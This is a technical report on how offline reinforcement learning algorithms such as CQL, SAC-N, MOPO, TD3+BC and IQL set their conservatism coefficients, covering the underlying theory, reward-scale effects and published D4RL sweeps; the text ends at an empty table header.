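# Tuning Conservatism Coefficients in Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Online Evaluation

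## What offline reinforcement learning is and why it needs a conservatism setting

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from rewards, usually by trying actions and observing what follows. In offline reinforcement learning (offline RL), which older papers call batch reinforcement learning, the program learns only from a fixed log of past behavior and doesn't act in the real environment until training ends. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) lists medicine, robotics and autonomous driving among the natural uses, because trial and error in these fields is expensive or dangerous.

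Offline RL algorithms usually have a number that sets how closely the learned behavior must stay to what the logged data supports. Its name and its place in the algorithm vary, so this report calls every version a "conservatism coefficient". The algorithms need it because of how they estimate future rewards.

### States, returns, policies and critics

At each step the learner observes a state s (for a simulated robot, its joint angles and speeds), takes an action a (the torques on its joints) and receives a reward r(s, a), a number that scores the step. The return adds up the rewards over time:

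R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later rewards less weight. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away gets a little over a third of the weight of an immediate reward.

A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return, J(π) = E[R]. The policy that produced the log is called the behavior policy, and it may be a human operator, an older controller, or a mixture of several.

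Most of the algorithms at issue also learn a critic, or Q-function, which estimates the return from taking a given action now and following the policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) ≈ E[R, starting with a in s and then following π]

The log consists of transitions, each holding a state, an action, a reward and the next state s′. The critic learns from them through the Bellman backup, which moves its current estimate toward the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next step:

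Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, a′), where π supplies a′

Training alternates between improving the critic in this way and shifting the policy toward the actions to which the critic gives high values.

### How the critic comes to overestimate unfamiliar actions

Everything in the backup comes from the log except a′, which comes from the policy being trained. Once this policy departs from the behavior policy, a′ may be out-of-distribution, meaning that the log rarely or never contains that action in that state. The critic still outputs a value for it, extrapolated from what it learned about other actions.

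For example, suppose the log covers one action in s′ well, with a true value of 6, and ten unfamiliar actions each have a true value of 4. The critic's estimates for those ten range from 1 to 9, and their errors may well average out to zero. But the policy moves toward the highest estimate, so the backup uses 9. With no immediate reward, the target for the previous step becomes 0.99 × 9, or about 8.9, when the true value of the best action would give only 5.9. This error is now in the value of a logged action, and further backups carry it to earlier steps.

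A learner with access to the environment would try the overrated action, see its low return and correct the estimate. An offline learner can't try the action. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error. They trained a standard algorithm, DDPG, on logs from Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. One log held a million steps from a learner with a lot of random noise in its actions, and another held a million steps from an expert. In a third test, two agents learned from the same stream of data, but only one of them collected it. The offline agent did much worse than the data-collecting agent in every test. The third test is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and data but only one had chosen the actions. With the expert log, the offline agent soon began choosing non-expert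 actions and its value estimates diverged.

A larger log does not reliably help. Levine and colleagues reproduce an experiment with soft actor-critic (SAC), another standard algorithm, on the simulated running robot HalfCheetah. The return rose early in training and then fell sharply, and adding data did not generally prevent the fall.

### Three ways of applying conservatism

During training, a value penalty lowers the critic's value estimates for actions that the data do not support, which makes the policy less likely to move toward them. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced the best-known version, CQL. A behavior constraint instead penalizes the policy's distance from the behavior policy.

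A support constraint is looser and allows any action the behavior policy might plausibly take, even if only rarely. Levine and colleagues illustrate the difference with a corridor in which the behavior policy strongly prefers stepping left, but reaching the goal requires moving right. A policy can learn the best route if it only has to stay among the logged actions, but not if it also has to keep close to their proportions in the log.

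Kumar, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, give a generic form for conservative methods, which choose the policy that maximizes

J_D(π) − αD(π, π_β)

Here J_D is the return in a model of the environment built only from the logged transitions, D measures the distance between the learned policy and the behavior policy π_β, and α is the conservatism coefficient.

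### D4RL, and the two ways a setting can be wrong

Much of the evidence on how α affects results comes from *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark released to give the field common datasets. It pairs fixed logs, typically of a million steps, with simulators in which researchers can measure a policy trained on the logs. The tasks include making robots run, navigating mazes, controlling a robotic hand, working in a kitchen, controlling traffic and driving. Several logs often share one simulator. HalfCheetah, for example, has logs from a random policy, from a half-trained "medium" policy and from mixtures.

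Raw returns differ in scale between tasks, so D4RL reports a normalized score:

score = 100 × (return − random policy's return) / (expert's return − random policy's return)

A score of 0 therefore means performance equal to a random policy's, and 100 means performance equal to a task-specific expert's, though scores can fall outside that range. The formula remains in use. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists random and expert returns of −280.18 and 12,135.0 for HalfCheetah, so a raw return of 5,000 gives a score of about 42.5. In *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2022) consider expert performance too optimistic a reference for policies trained on weak data, and normalize by the best policy that collected the data instead.

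The nonprofit Farama Foundation's *Announcing Minari* (2023) introduced Minari, a standard format and collection for offline datasets, and announced a plan to replace D4RL with it. According to the foundation's *D4RL* page, Minari's versions of the D4RL datasets follow the same principles but do not all match the originals, so scores on the two may not be comparable.

If the coefficient is too small, the policy can exploit the critic's errors, and if it is too large, the distance term dominates and the policy ends up imitating the log, including its faults. The D4RL scores that Kumar and colleagues report for HalfCheetah show both failures. Plain SAC has no conservatism, and CQL adds a value penalty to it. Behavior cloning trains a policy only to reproduce the logged actions, which is roughly where an extreme behavior constraint leads.

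| HalfCheetah log | SAC | Behavior cloning | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | −1.9 | 107.0 | 104.8 |
| Medium | −4.3 | 36.1 | 44.4 |
| Random | 30.5 | 2.1 | 35.4 |
| Random and expert mixed | 53.0 | 1.3 | 92.5 |

On the expert log, imitation performs nearly as well as one could want, and the unconstrained algorithm does worse than random. On the random log, the unconstrained algorithm does better than imitation. Levine and colleagues explain that when the behavior policy chooses uniformly at random, every action is in-distribution, so an algorithm without constraints can do very well. Penalizing distance from that policy would then hurt performance by forcing the learned policy to stay close to random. The robot and the simulator are the same in all four rows, so a practitioner could not have determined from the task alone how much conservatism to use.

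The table compares whole algorithms, so it shows results at the extremes of conservatism but not between them. It also shows that too much conservatism does not guarantee even the average performance of the log. Cloning scored 1.3 on a log that included expert data, perhaps because blending competent and random movements does not produce a competent gait.

### Why held-out data do not settle the matter

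In supervised learning, a setting like this would be fairly easy to choose. One trains several models with different values and keeps the one with the lowest prediction loss on examples kept out of training. This works because those examples resemble the cases the model will face and the loss measures what the user cares about.

A new policy's return depends on the states and actions it leads to, but the held-out part of a log records those the old policy led to. Kumar and colleagues, in the robotics workflow paper, write that return "does not have a direct proxy that can be computed offline". One can still compute losses on the held-out data, such as the error in predicting logged actions. But that error measures imitation, and minimizing it would favor heavy conservatism whether or not the logged actions were good.

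The Bellman error can mislead, though it is a more tempting candidate. It is the gap between the two sides of the backup, called the temporal-difference (TD) error on a single transition. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) gives a two-state example. Every reward is zero, so every true value is zero, and the log contains only the step from the first state to the second. If a critic assigns 99 to the first state and 100 to the second, its Bellman error at γ = 0.99 is zero, since 99 = 0 + 0.99 × 100, but its value for the first state is wrong by 99. More copies of the same transition, held out or not, would not reveal the mistake.

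Complete data would remove that problem, but errors in the value estimates on the two sides of the Bellman equation can still cancel. At γ = 0.99, an average Bellman error of 1 is compatible with an average value error anywhere from about 0.5 to 100.

The same paper tests this in simulation, with separate datasets for training and measurement. On the noisiest HalfCheetah data, a critic trained to minimize Bellman error directly reached a mean squared Bellman error of 0.09, but its values were off by 50% of the average true value. Fitted Q-evaluation, an off-policy estimator that applies the backup repeatedly, had a Bellman error of 144.04 and was off by 25%. The critic with the lower Bellman error was less accurate on all five simulated robots, at every level of noise. Bellman error did track value error well when the data came from the policy under evaluation and the comparison stayed within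 one algorithm. Someone choosing a conservatism coefficient can stay within one algorithm but can hardly meet the condition on the data, because each candidate policy differs from the one that produced it.

A critic's estimate of its own policy's value is also an unreliable guide to setting the coefficient. *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Paine, Paduraru et al., 2020) compared policies from three algorithms on ten simulated tasks. On the humanoid tasks, the algorithm with no pull toward the logged behavior looked best by its critics' estimates but performed worst. A critic overestimates more when its policy is freer to depart from the logged behavior, and the coefficient is supposed to limit that freedom.

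### Tuning, selection and the measures of success

The conservatism coefficient is a training hyperparameter. Practitioners choose its value, or a rule for setting it, before training, as they do network size, learning rate and number of training steps. Paine and colleagues distinguish selection, which means picking the best policy from a set already trained with different hyperparameters, from tuning, which also includes a strategy for deciding which hyperparameters to try. Offline policy selection is selection using only logged data.

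In practice, a few real trials may be possible. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov use the term "online evaluation budget" for the number of policies one may run in the environment. In the strictest case the budget is one, so the first policy run is also the final choice.

Two measures describe how well an offline method selects. Both compare its estimates with the policies' actual returns, which researchers obtain by running every candidate in a simulator. Spearman's rank correlation asks whether the estimates put the candidates in the right order. *HOPE* (2023), a paper on policy evaluation in teaching and medicine, gives it as the covariance of the two rankings divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from 1 for a perfect order to −1 for a reversed one. Without ties it equals

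ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of policies and d is the difference between a policy's two ranks.

Regret@k measures how much return is lost by choosing policies based on their estimates. It equals the actual return of the best candidate overall minus the best actual return among the k policies with the highest estimates. *Supervised Off-Policy Ranking* (2021) divides this difference by the gap in return between the best and worst candidates, so 0 means no loss and 1 means the greatest possible loss. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) uses the same normalization with k = 1.

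Suppose, with invented numbers, that five policies differ only in their coefficient, and that two offline methods estimate their scores:

| Coefficient | Actual score | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12 | 95 | 15 |
| 0.5 | 58 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 70 | 72 | 10 |
| 5 | 64 | 66 | 66 |
| 20 | 40 | 45 | 45 |

Method A ranks the policies correctly except that it puts the worst one first, the kind of mistake an overestimating critic produces. Method B ranks them correctly except that it puts the best one last. Each method misplaces one policy by four ranks and the other four by one rank each, so Σd² = 20 and the rank correlation is 0 for both. But Method A selects the policy that scores 12, for a regret@1 of 58, or 1.0 after normalization. Method B selects the policy that scores 64, for a regret@1 of 6, or about 0.10. With a budget of two trials, Method A does better because its top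 two include the best policy. Its regret@2 is 0, while Method B's is still 6.

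## How the coefficient enters each algorithm, and what theory says its size should be

Papers call the conservatism coefficient α, λ, η, τ or N, and raising it makes some algorithms more conservative and others less. It weights a gap between value estimates in one method and a squared distance between actions in another. You therefore can't use a good value for one algorithm to choose the value for another.

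### Value penalties

Conservative Q-learning (CQL) changes how the critic learns and leaves the policy update alone. Kumar and colleagues add one term to the usual squared Bellman error, so that the critic minimizes

α ( E_μ[Q(s, a)] − E_β[Q(s, a)] ) + ½ E[(Q(s, a) − y)²]

Here y = r + γQ(s′, a′) is the Bellman target. Both averages in the first bracket are over logged states, but E_μ uses actions from a distribution μ that favors high estimated values, while E_β uses the logged actions. Minimizing the bracket lowers the estimated values of actions whose current estimates are high and raises those of logged actions. Where these are the same actions, the two effects cancel. Setting α = 0 gives an ordinary critic. A larger α lowers the estimated values of unfamiliar actions further but allows more Bellman error. The most common version replaces E_μ[Q(s, a)] with log Σ_a exp Q(s, a), a smooth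 approximation of the highest action value in the state.

CQL can also adjust α during training. The user sets a threshold τ instead, and the algorithm solves

min over Q, max over α ≥ 0 of: α (gap − τ) + ½ E[(Q(s, a) − y)²]

where "gap" is the first bracket of the earlier objective. While the gap exceeds τ, α rises and the penalty gets stronger. Once the gap drops below τ, α falls toward zero. A smaller τ is therefore more conservative.

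This version did better than a fixed α of 5 in Kumar and colleagues' comparison, most clearly on mazes that a simulated four-legged robot has to cross. On one medium-sized maze it scored 0.53, against 0.21 for the fixed α. But someone still has to choose τ, and the same paper tried 2, 5 and 10. At τ = 2, α sometimes rose into the millions and pushed value estimates down to around −1,000,000. On logs of human demonstrations, τ = 10 let the estimates diverge above 1,000,000 in a number of cases, while τ = 5 worked. Kumar and colleagues made these choices by looking at predicted values on logged data, without running a policy. This check catches estimates in the millions, but it can't show whether 5 or 10 produces the better policy for the simulated running robots, because both gave stable estimates there.

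SAC-N gets its conservatism from the number of critics. An, Moon and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, train N critics side by side and use the lowest of their N estimates, both in the Bellman target and in the policy update. If the estimates for an action scatter like draws from a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, the lowest one is on average about

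m − Φ⁻¹( (N − π/8) / (N − π/4 + 1) ) σ

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution and π is, for once, the number 3.14 and not a policy. The multiplier on σ comes to about 0.60 for 2 critics, 1.56 for 10, 2.25 for 50 and 3.03 for 500. N is a blunt instrument, since going from 10 critics to 500 only about doubles the penalty.

The size of the penalty also depends on σ, which measures how much the critics' estimates differ. Logged actions get a small penalty because training moves all the critics toward similar targets for those actions. An unfamiliar action gets a large penalty only if the critics extrapolate differently, so the policy may still take unfamiliar actions for which their estimates are similar. An and colleagues found that SAC-N chose actions further from the logged ones than CQL did.

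The weakness is that critics can agree and all be wrong. On the medium Hopper log, SAC-N needed 500 critics to learn stably, and when Kumar and colleagues took the minimum over 20 critics on a medium Hopper log, the value estimate was still too high by 885,000. An and colleagues traced the problem to the slopes of the critics. Suppose that all critics agree on a logged action, that each is locally a straight line around it, and that the smallest cosine similarity between any two of their slopes is 1 − ε. Then there is some direction in which, at distance k from the logged action, the variance of their estimates is at most

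k²ε(N − 1) / (N d)

where d is the number of action dimensions. When the slopes are nearly parallel, ε is close to zero, and actions along that direction escape the penalty almost entirely.

Their second algorithm, EDAC, therefore adds a term to the critic loss, weighted by η, that penalizes parallel slopes. It needed fewer than 50 critics on the Hopper tasks, where SAC-N needed 200 to 500, but it has two conservatism settings, N and η, instead of one. With η = 0 it reduces to SAC-N, and if N is also 2, it reduces to plain SAC. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) lists the ranges over which users tune these settings: 5 to 200 critics for SAC-N, and 10 to 50 critics with η from 0 to 1,000 for EDAC. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes SAC-N as often requiring a large ensemble.

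MOPO applies its penalty to the rewards. It is a model-based method, which means that it first learns a simulator from the log and then trains the policy inside it. The danger is that the policy will find profitable events that happen only in the simulator. MOPO replaces each reward with

r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

where u estimates how uncertain the learned model is at that point. A larger λ keeps the policy closer to situations that the model predicts confidently. *MOPO* (2020) proves that the resulting policy π̂ satisfies

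J(π̂) ≥ max over π of { J(π) − 2λε(π) }

where ε(π) is the expected uncertainty that a policy π meets. The learned policy is therefore nearly as good as any policy that stays where the model is reliable, but the guarantee against more adventurous policies weakens as λ grows.

The proof requires that u never understate the model's true error. *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that one can only try to bound this error, because the true dynamics are unknown. In practice, u is typically the disagreement among several learned models (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found such measures good at flagging wrong predictions but less accurate at flagging situations far from the logged data. So λ has to make up for whatever u misses, and the theorem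 gives no value for λ that would do this. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) reports that, with data from a four-legged robot, a λ of 0.5 or less let the policy exploit model errors, while a λ of 2 or more made it too cautious.

MOReL, a related method, ends a simulated episode when its models' predictions differ by more than a threshold. This threshold takes the place of λ, and a lower threshold is more conservative.

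### Behavior constraints

Behavior Regularized Actor-Critic (BRAC) can penalize distance from the behavior policy in two places. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) writes them in a common notation, with F for the distance between the policy's action and the logged one. The policy, or actor, maximizes

E[Q(s, π(s)) − αF(π(s), a)]

and the critic learns toward the target

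r + γ( Q(s′, a′) − αF(a′, â′) )

where a′ is the policy's next action and â′ the logged next action. A term in the policy update discourages unusual actions in the current state. A term in the critic's target lowers the values themselves, and the backups then carry it to earlier steps, so that an action also loses value for leading to states where the policy will later depart from the log.

*Behavior Regularized Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which introduced BRAC, found the critic version slightly better in most cases, but it can be hard to tune. *FOCAL* (2020), which applied BRAC to learning across many tasks, found that training on complex tasks usually needed an extremely large coefficient in the critic to converge, which produced huge negative value estimates. When the penalty was only in the policy update, the estimates stayed near the real values.

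A different weakness of penalizing only the policy is that nothing corrects the critic. *BRAC+* (2021) proves that value estimates can diverge under mild assumptions even when the policy update includes a behavior constraint. Kumar and colleagues saw a similar problem when they trained BEAR, another policy-constraint method, on the expert Hopper log. BEAR's critic assigned higher values to the best of several random actions than to the logged expert actions. The difference grew during training, and performance eventually deteriorated. A coefficient that initially holds the policy near the log may therefore stop doing so as the critic's errors grow.

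TD3+BC is the simplest of these methods. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, take TD3, a standard algorithm with a deterministic policy, and add a behavior cloning term to its policy update, which then maximizes

E[ λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)² ]

Here λ multiplies the value and not the penalty, so a larger λ means less conservatism. Fujimoto and Gu observed that the balance depends heavily on how large the values are. With actions between −1 and 1, the squared difference can't exceed 4, but Q can have any size, depending on the rewards. They therefore set

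λ = α / (average of |Q(s, a)| over the data)

and used α = 2.5 throughout their experiments. In practice the algorithm computes the average over each small training batch.

ReBRAC builds on TD3+BC and restores BRAC's penalty in the critic, with separate coefficients for the actor and critic. Jackson and colleagues give tuning ranges of 0.0005 to 1 for the actor coefficient and 0 to 0.1 for the critic coefficient, compared with 1 to 4 for TD3+BC's α. The actor range spans a factor of 2,000, and the reported best settings differ across D4RL datasets.

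### Support constraints and implicit Q-learning

BCQ, BEAR and SPOT each apply a support constraint in a different way. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup proposed BCQ in the paper that named extrapolation error. BCQ trains a generative model to imitate the logged actions. The model proposes several candidate actions, a second network can shift each one within a fixed range, and the policy takes the candidate with the highest estimated value. With a range of zero and one candidate, BCQ is equivalent to behavior cloning. As the range and the number of candidates grow, it approaches ordinary Q-learning. The version for discrete actions instead uses a probability cutoff. It excludes any action whose estimated probability, divided by that of the most likely action, falls below the cutoff, so a higher cutoff is more conservative.

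BEAR caps the maximum mean discrepancy between the learned policy and the behavior policy, a distance estimated from samples of each. When estimated from only a few actions, this distance is meant to reflect whether the two policies cover the same actions more than how often they take them. The user sets the cap, and the algorithm adjusts the weight of a penalty on the distance to meet it, much as CQL adjusts α to meet τ. SPOT (supported policy optimization) estimates the behavior policy's probability density with a generative model and penalizes actions where that density is low. Its coefficient is the weight on this penalty.

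All three depend on either a good estimate of the behavior policy or good samples from it. An and colleagues point out that these may be difficult to get when the log comes from several sources or the environment is high-dimensional. If the probabilities are badly estimated, a cutoff of 0.3 may admit actions that do not appear in the log.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL) has no explicit penalty, but two of its settings control how far the policy departs from the log. One is the expectile, κ. IQL avoids evaluating the critic on actions outside the log by learning a separate value V(s) for each state from the logged actions alone and using V(s′) in the Bellman target. It fits V by minimizing an asymmetric squared error on the difference Q(s, a) − V(s), in which positive differences get weight κ and negative ones get weight 1 − κ. At κ = 0.5 the weights are equal and V is the average value of the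 logged actions. As κ approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best logged action. A low expectile therefore values states as if the behavior policy will keep choosing the actions, while a high one values them as if the learned policy will choose the best logged action in each state.

The other setting governs how the policy uses these values. IQL trains the policy to imitate logged actions with weights

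exp( η(Q(s, a) − V(s)) )

so that better-than-usual actions count for more. The literature calls η the temperature, though it works as an inverse one: at η = 0 every action has the same weight and the result is behavior cloning, and a larger η concentrates the policy on the actions with the highest estimates. Jackson and colleagues list tuning ranges of 0.5 to 0.9 for the expectile and 0.5 to 10 for the temperature. Even the boldest setting only reweights actions in the log. A lucky logged action can still mislead it, since one good outcome in a random environment looks the same as a good action.

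### CQL's lower bound on policy value

Of all these coefficients, CQL's α has the most explicit theory about its size. The argument starts with a critic that is simply a table, with a separate entry for every state and action, and takes μ to be the policy π under evaluation. Setting the derivative of CQL's objective to zero gives the entry after one round of training:

Q_new(s, a) = BQ(s, a) − α( π(a | s) / π_β(a | s) − 1 )

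BQ stands for the ordinary Bellman backup. An action that π takes more often than the behavior policy loses value. An action that π takes less often gains some, so single entries in the table may be too high. But the average over the policy's own actions can only go down:

V_new(s) = BV(s) − αD(s)

D(s) = Σ π(a | s) ( π(a | s) / π_β(a | s) − 1 ) = Σ ( π(a | s) − π_β(a | s) )² / π_β(a | s)

with both sums over actions. The second form of D is a sum of squares divided by probabilities, so it is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same. Repeating the update until it settles gives

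V̂(s) = V(s) − α E[ D(s₀) + γD(s₁) + γ²D(s₂) + … ]

where s₀ = s and the later states are those that π goes on to visit. The estimated value V̂ equals the true value V minus a discounted sum of penalties along the policy's path. With exact backups, any positive α therefore makes the critic underestimate the policy's value, or at worst get it right.

The term that raises the values of logged actions keeps this underestimate modest. Without it, the bound holds for every entry in the table, which is safer but far more pessimistic. On the medium Hopper log, value estimates were too low by about 157 without the term, compared with 7.5 for standard CQL.

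Real backups are not exact, because the log contains only a sample of the rewards and next states. Kumar and colleagues assume that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error of a backup is at most

C R_max / ( (1 − γ) √n(s, a) )

R_max is the largest possible reward in absolute size, n(s, a) is the number of times the pair appears in the log, and C is a constant that depends on δ and on how variable the rewards and transitions are. Such errors can push values up, so the penalty has to outweigh them. In the form their proof arrives at, this holds if

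α ≥ max over (s, a) of [ C R_max / ( (1 − γ) √n(s, a) ) ] × max over s of [ 1 / D(s) ]

The required α is proportional to the size of the rewards and to the horizon 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 therefore multiplies the required α by ten. It falls by a factor of ten if the data contain a hundred times as many visits to the rarest state-action pair, and with unlimited data a tiny α is enough.

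CQL's settings for Atari games at least change in the direction the square-root rule predicts. Kumar and colleagues used α = 4 on logs with 1 percent of a learner's experience and α = 1 on logs with 10 percent. They therefore divided α by 4 for ten times the data, while the rule would divide it by about 3.2. They do not report deriving these values from the rule, so the match may well be a coincidence.

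### Why the condition does not give a practitioner a number

Using the condition requires knowing C, which depends on the variability of the true environment. That variability can be estimated from a log for state-action pairs it covers well, but the condition takes the maximum over all pairs, so the least-visited pair determines the minimum α. Suppose, for illustration, that C, R_max and D are all 1 and γ is 0.99. Then α must be at least 1 if the rarest pair appears 10,000 times, and at least 100 if it appears once. The same α applies even in states that appear thousands of times in the log.

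This worst case is typical in robotics, because joint angles and torques are continuous and hardly any exact state-action pair occurs twice. The theory is even less informative about pairs that never occur. It assumes that every action has positive probability in the log, and it substitutes a very large finite error where a count is zero.

The factor 1/D(s) makes the condition circular, because D depends on the learned policy and the learned policy depends on α. As the learned policy approaches the behavior policy, D goes to zero and the required α goes to infinity. The penalty disappears when the two policies agree, but the sampling error doesn't, so no finite α can guarantee an underestimate there. Raising α to satisfy the condition would pull the learned policy toward the behavior policy, and might then require a still larger α.

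In practice, the critic is a neural network rather than a table. Kumar and colleagues extend the result to critics that are linear in fixed features, but α must then also compensate for values that the features can't represent. For neural networks, they analyze a single small gradient step under the neural tangent kernel approximation, which treats a very wide network as if it were linear in its parameters. Their D4RL experiments ran for a million steps with ordinary networks, and they leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks to future work. They also checked the bound on three Hopper datasets. CQL underestimated the true return on all three, by 7.5 to 43, so the bound can hold in practice even where it hasn't been proved.

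Even if a practitioner could compute the threshold, it would not identify the best α, because the lower bound holds at the threshold and at every larger value, including values so large that the policy merely imitates the log. The bound ensures that the critic's estimate is pessimistic, but this does not guarantee a high return. Another theorem in the same paper bounds how much worse the learned policy can be than the behavior policy, which produced the log. The sampling-error part of that bound contains a term that grows with 1/(1 − γ)². The theorem does not compare the learned policy with the best policy that another α might have produced.

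### Reward scale and a two-action example

Reward scale appears in the condition through R_max, but its effect on α is easier to see in a problem small enough to solve by hand. Kumar and colleagues prove that CQL in effect maximizes the return estimated from the log, minus α times the accumulated D. This is the generic form J_D(π) − αD(π, π_β) from the robotics workflow paper, where Kumar and colleagues list CQL as a special case. For a policy that always takes the same action, D is 1/p − 1, where p is that action's probability in the log.

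In an example task with one state and one step, discounting has no effect. The behavior policy takes action 1 with probability 0.9 and action 2 with probability 0.1. Their estimated values are 1.0 and 1.5.

- Always taking action 1 scores 1.0 − α(1/0.9 − 1), or about 1.0 − 0.11α.
- Always taking action 2 scores 1.5 − α(1/0.1 − 1), or 1.5 − 9α.

The scores are equal at α = 0.5/8.89, or about 0.056. Below that, action 2 wins, and above it, action 1 does.

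If the policy may mix the two actions, the change is gradual. The best probability for action 2 is 0.1 + 0.0225/α, up to a maximum of 1. It is 1 for any α up to 0.025, one half at the switching point of about 0.056, and 0.145 at α = 0.5. As α grows further, it approaches 0.1, the probability that the behavior policy gives action 2.

Multiplying all rewards by ten, for example by counting in cents instead of dimes, raises the values to 10 and 15 but leaves the penalties unchanged. The α at which the preferred action switches then rises to about 0.56, so an α of 0.1, which favored action 1 before, now favors action 2 even though the problem is the same. A reported α can therefore be interpreted only together with the reward scale it was used with.

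The automatic version of CQL also depends on the reward scale, because τ is a limit on a difference between values. In the example, the gap between log Σ exp Q and the average logged value is about 0.92 in the original units and 4.51 after the multiplication. With τ = 2, α would fall toward zero in the first case, switching the penalty off, and rise in the second.

TD3+BC removes the effect of reward scale by dividing by the average logged value. In a one-step example with action values of 1 and 1.5 and an average logged value of 1.05, the normalized difference is 0.48, and it stays 0.48 if every reward is multiplied by ten. But the division also makes the result depend on where zero lies. Adding 10 to every reward raises the values to 11 and 11.5 and the average to 11.05, so the normalized difference shrinks to 0.045 and the imitation term counts for over ten times as much. The effect is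 larger in long tasks, since at γ = 0.99 a constant bonus of 1 per step raises every value by as much as 100 without changing which actions are best.

IQL has the reverse pattern. Its expectile does not depend on the units of reward. At κ = 0.9, the fitted V in the example is 1.25, halfway between the values of the two actions, and multiplying the rewards by ten gives 12.5, which is still halfway. The temperature does depend on the units. The imitation weights make action 2 the more likely choice when η exceeds about 4.4, but multiplying the rewards by ten lowers that threshold to about 0.44. Adding a constant to the rewards in this one-step task does not change the weights, because they depend only on Q − V.

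The same reasoning applies to the other objectives. The last column of the table gives the change that would keep a method's behavior the same after all rewards are multiplied by ten.

| Setting | More conservative when | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| CQL, fixed α | higher | × 10 |
| CQL, threshold τ | lower | increase, not exactly tenfold |
| SAC-N, number of critics | higher | none |
| EDAC, diversity weight η | higher | × 100 |
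| MOPO, λ | higher | × 10 |
| BRAC, α | higher | × 10 |
| TD3+BC, α | lower | none |
| ReBRAC, actor coefficient | higher | none |
| ReBRAC, critic coefficient | higher | × 10 |
| BCQ, perturbation range | narrower | none |
| BEAR, distance threshold | lower | none |
| IQL, expectile | lower | none |
| IQL, temperature η | lower | ÷ 10 |

EDAC's factor is 100 because η multiplies the similarity of slopes, which has no units, and the result is added to a squared error in value. MOPO's entry assumes that u measures disagreement about the next state, as it does in Jackson and colleagues' version. ReBRAC normalizes the values in its policy update, as TD3+BC does, but its critic still subtracts the coefficient times an action distance directly from a value. The entries for SAC-N and EDAC ignore SAC's bonus for random behavior, which has a scale of its own. All the entries are idealized, since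 a network trained at a fixed learning rate won't scale its estimates exactly with the rewards.

A coefficient that needs no adjustment for reward scale may still need adjustment for the dataset. If the rewards in the example stayed the same but the behavior policy took action 2 only 1 percent of the time, the α above which CQL prefers action 1 would fall from 0.056 to about 0.005. If the behavior policy took both actions equally often, the two penalties would be equal and CQL would prefer action 2 at any α. The reward estimates alone can't determine whether α should be above or below the threshold. In the original example, an α above 0.056 sacrifices reward unnecessarily if the estimate of 1.5 is accurate, but an α below 0.056 leads the policy to choose the wrong action if that estimate reflects a few lucky trials.

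## Experiments that vary the coefficient

In a sweep, researchers train one algorithm on one log with several coefficient values, then run each resulting policy in the simulator. A practitioner without a simulator can't do this, but published sweeps show how much the coefficient affects return and whether good values follow a pattern. Scores are D4RL's normalized scores unless another unit is given. The number after ± is the standard deviation across seeds, which are training runs that differ only in their random starting conditions.

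### What each kind of mistake costs

One variant of CQL penalizes the policy's proposed actions only when they look unfamiliar, meaning that a generative model trained on the log reconstructs them with more error than it averages on logged actions. The table gives this variant's HalfCheetah scores at α = 0, at three positive values in rising order (the highest at least 10), and at the best α found for each log. A medium-replay log contains all the data collected while training a policy to medium skill, and a medium-expert log combines data from a medium policy and an expert.

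| HalfCheetah log | α = 0 | Three rising values of α | Best α found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 48.3 ± 19.2 | 60.3, 51.1, 46.5 | 68.3 (α = 0.05) |
| Medium-replay | 37.5 ± 12.3 | 50.7, 46.0, 43.7 | 57.2 (α = 0.2) |
| Medium-expert | 16.6 ± 6.7 | 92.2, 98.8, 96.8 | 98.8 (α = 4) |

As α increased, the score rose and then fell on every log, but by different amounts. On the medium log, the score was 22 points below its peak at the highest α and 20 points below it with no penalty. On the medium-expert log, these gaps were 2 and 82 points, respectively.

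The difference makes sense if a very conservative policy does about as well as the best behavior in its log. The medium log contains only mediocre behavior, and 46.5 is close to the 43.2 that behavior cloning scored in tests by An and colleagues. The medium-expert log also contains expert behavior. Cloning scored only 44.0 there because it imitates both policies, but this variant mainly penalizes unfamiliar actions, so the critic can still assign higher values to the expert's actions than to the mediocre ones.

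Too little conservatism also gives less predictable results than too much. On the medium log, scores varied by ±19.2 across seeds without a penalty and by only ±0.3 at the highest α. With too little conservatism, one training run may produce a good policy and the next a useless one, whereas too much gives roughly the same mediocre policy every time.

SAC-N gives broader evidence of what happens when conservatism is too weak, because with two critics it is plain SAC. An and colleagues tested both on 18 logs with four seeds each. Each cell below gives SAC's score, followed by the score with a larger ensemble. A full-replay log contains all the data an agent collected while training to expert level.

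| Log | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
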